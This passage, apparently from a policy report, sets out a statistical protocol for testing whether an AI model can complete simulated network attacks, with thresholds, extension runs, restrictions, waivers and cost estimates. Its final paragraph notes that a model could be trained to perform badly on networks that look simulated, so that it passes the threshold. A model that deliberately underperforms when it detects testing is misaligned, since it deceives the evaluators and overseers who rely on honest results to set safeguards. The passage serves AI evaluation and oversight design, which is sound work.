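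| Extension | The company may request 150 more runs, once. The evaluator adds them to the first 50, and the model clears the current level if it completes at most 44 attacks in all. |
| Early warning | After one completed attack, the company starts preparing safeguards and may not loosen the threshold or the test before the next result. |
| Trigger and consequence | At 10 completed attacks, the company limits the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. At 21, it also releases no stronger model until outside testers have failed to get around its safeguards. |
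| Reporting | The company publishes the result against both levels. |
| Waiver | The chief executive and the head of an outside oversight body sign a public waiver. It lasts 60 days, and they may renew it once. |

Suppose a model completes 11 of the 50 attacks, or 22%. Under a plain 30% threshold, the company would report that the model was safely below it. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would complete 11 or fewer attacks about 14% of the time. Because the result does not rule out a true rate of 30%, the company must let only vetted customers use the model's hacking abilities. It must also report that the model scored above the original level of 20%.

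The company then asks for the extension and keeps the restrictions in place while it waits. The model completes 33 of the 150 additional attacks, for a total of 44 of 200. Its score is still 22%, but the larger sample makes the result more certain. A model at 30% would score this low less than 1% of the time. The standard is stricter here because the model gets a second chance to pass, and it keeps the overall chance of wrongly clearing a model at 30% below 5%. The company may lift the restrictions, though one more completed attack would have kept them in place. It must still publish that the model did not clear the original level, so readers can see that the change from 20% to 30% made the difference.

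To serve unvetted customers before the extra runs finished, the company would need a waiver. The two signatories would have to publish the score of 11 and explain what other precautions the company was taking. If the new results had not arrived after 60 days, the restrictions would return unless both signatories signed again.

The computing costs would be modest. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 50 runs would cost up to $25,000 (5 billion tokens) and 200 runs up to $100,000 (20 billion tokens). The evaluators' time would probably cost more than the computing, and false alarms would probably cost the most. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete at least 10 of the first 50 attacks about 56% of the time, so the company would often have to restrict a model that was below the current level.

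The company could still try to game this threshold by training the model to perform badly on networks that look simulated, or by lobbying for a lenient evaluator. Even with honest testing, a 22% success rate on five artificial networks does not measure how often the model would succeed against real ones, where defenders may notice the attack and respond.
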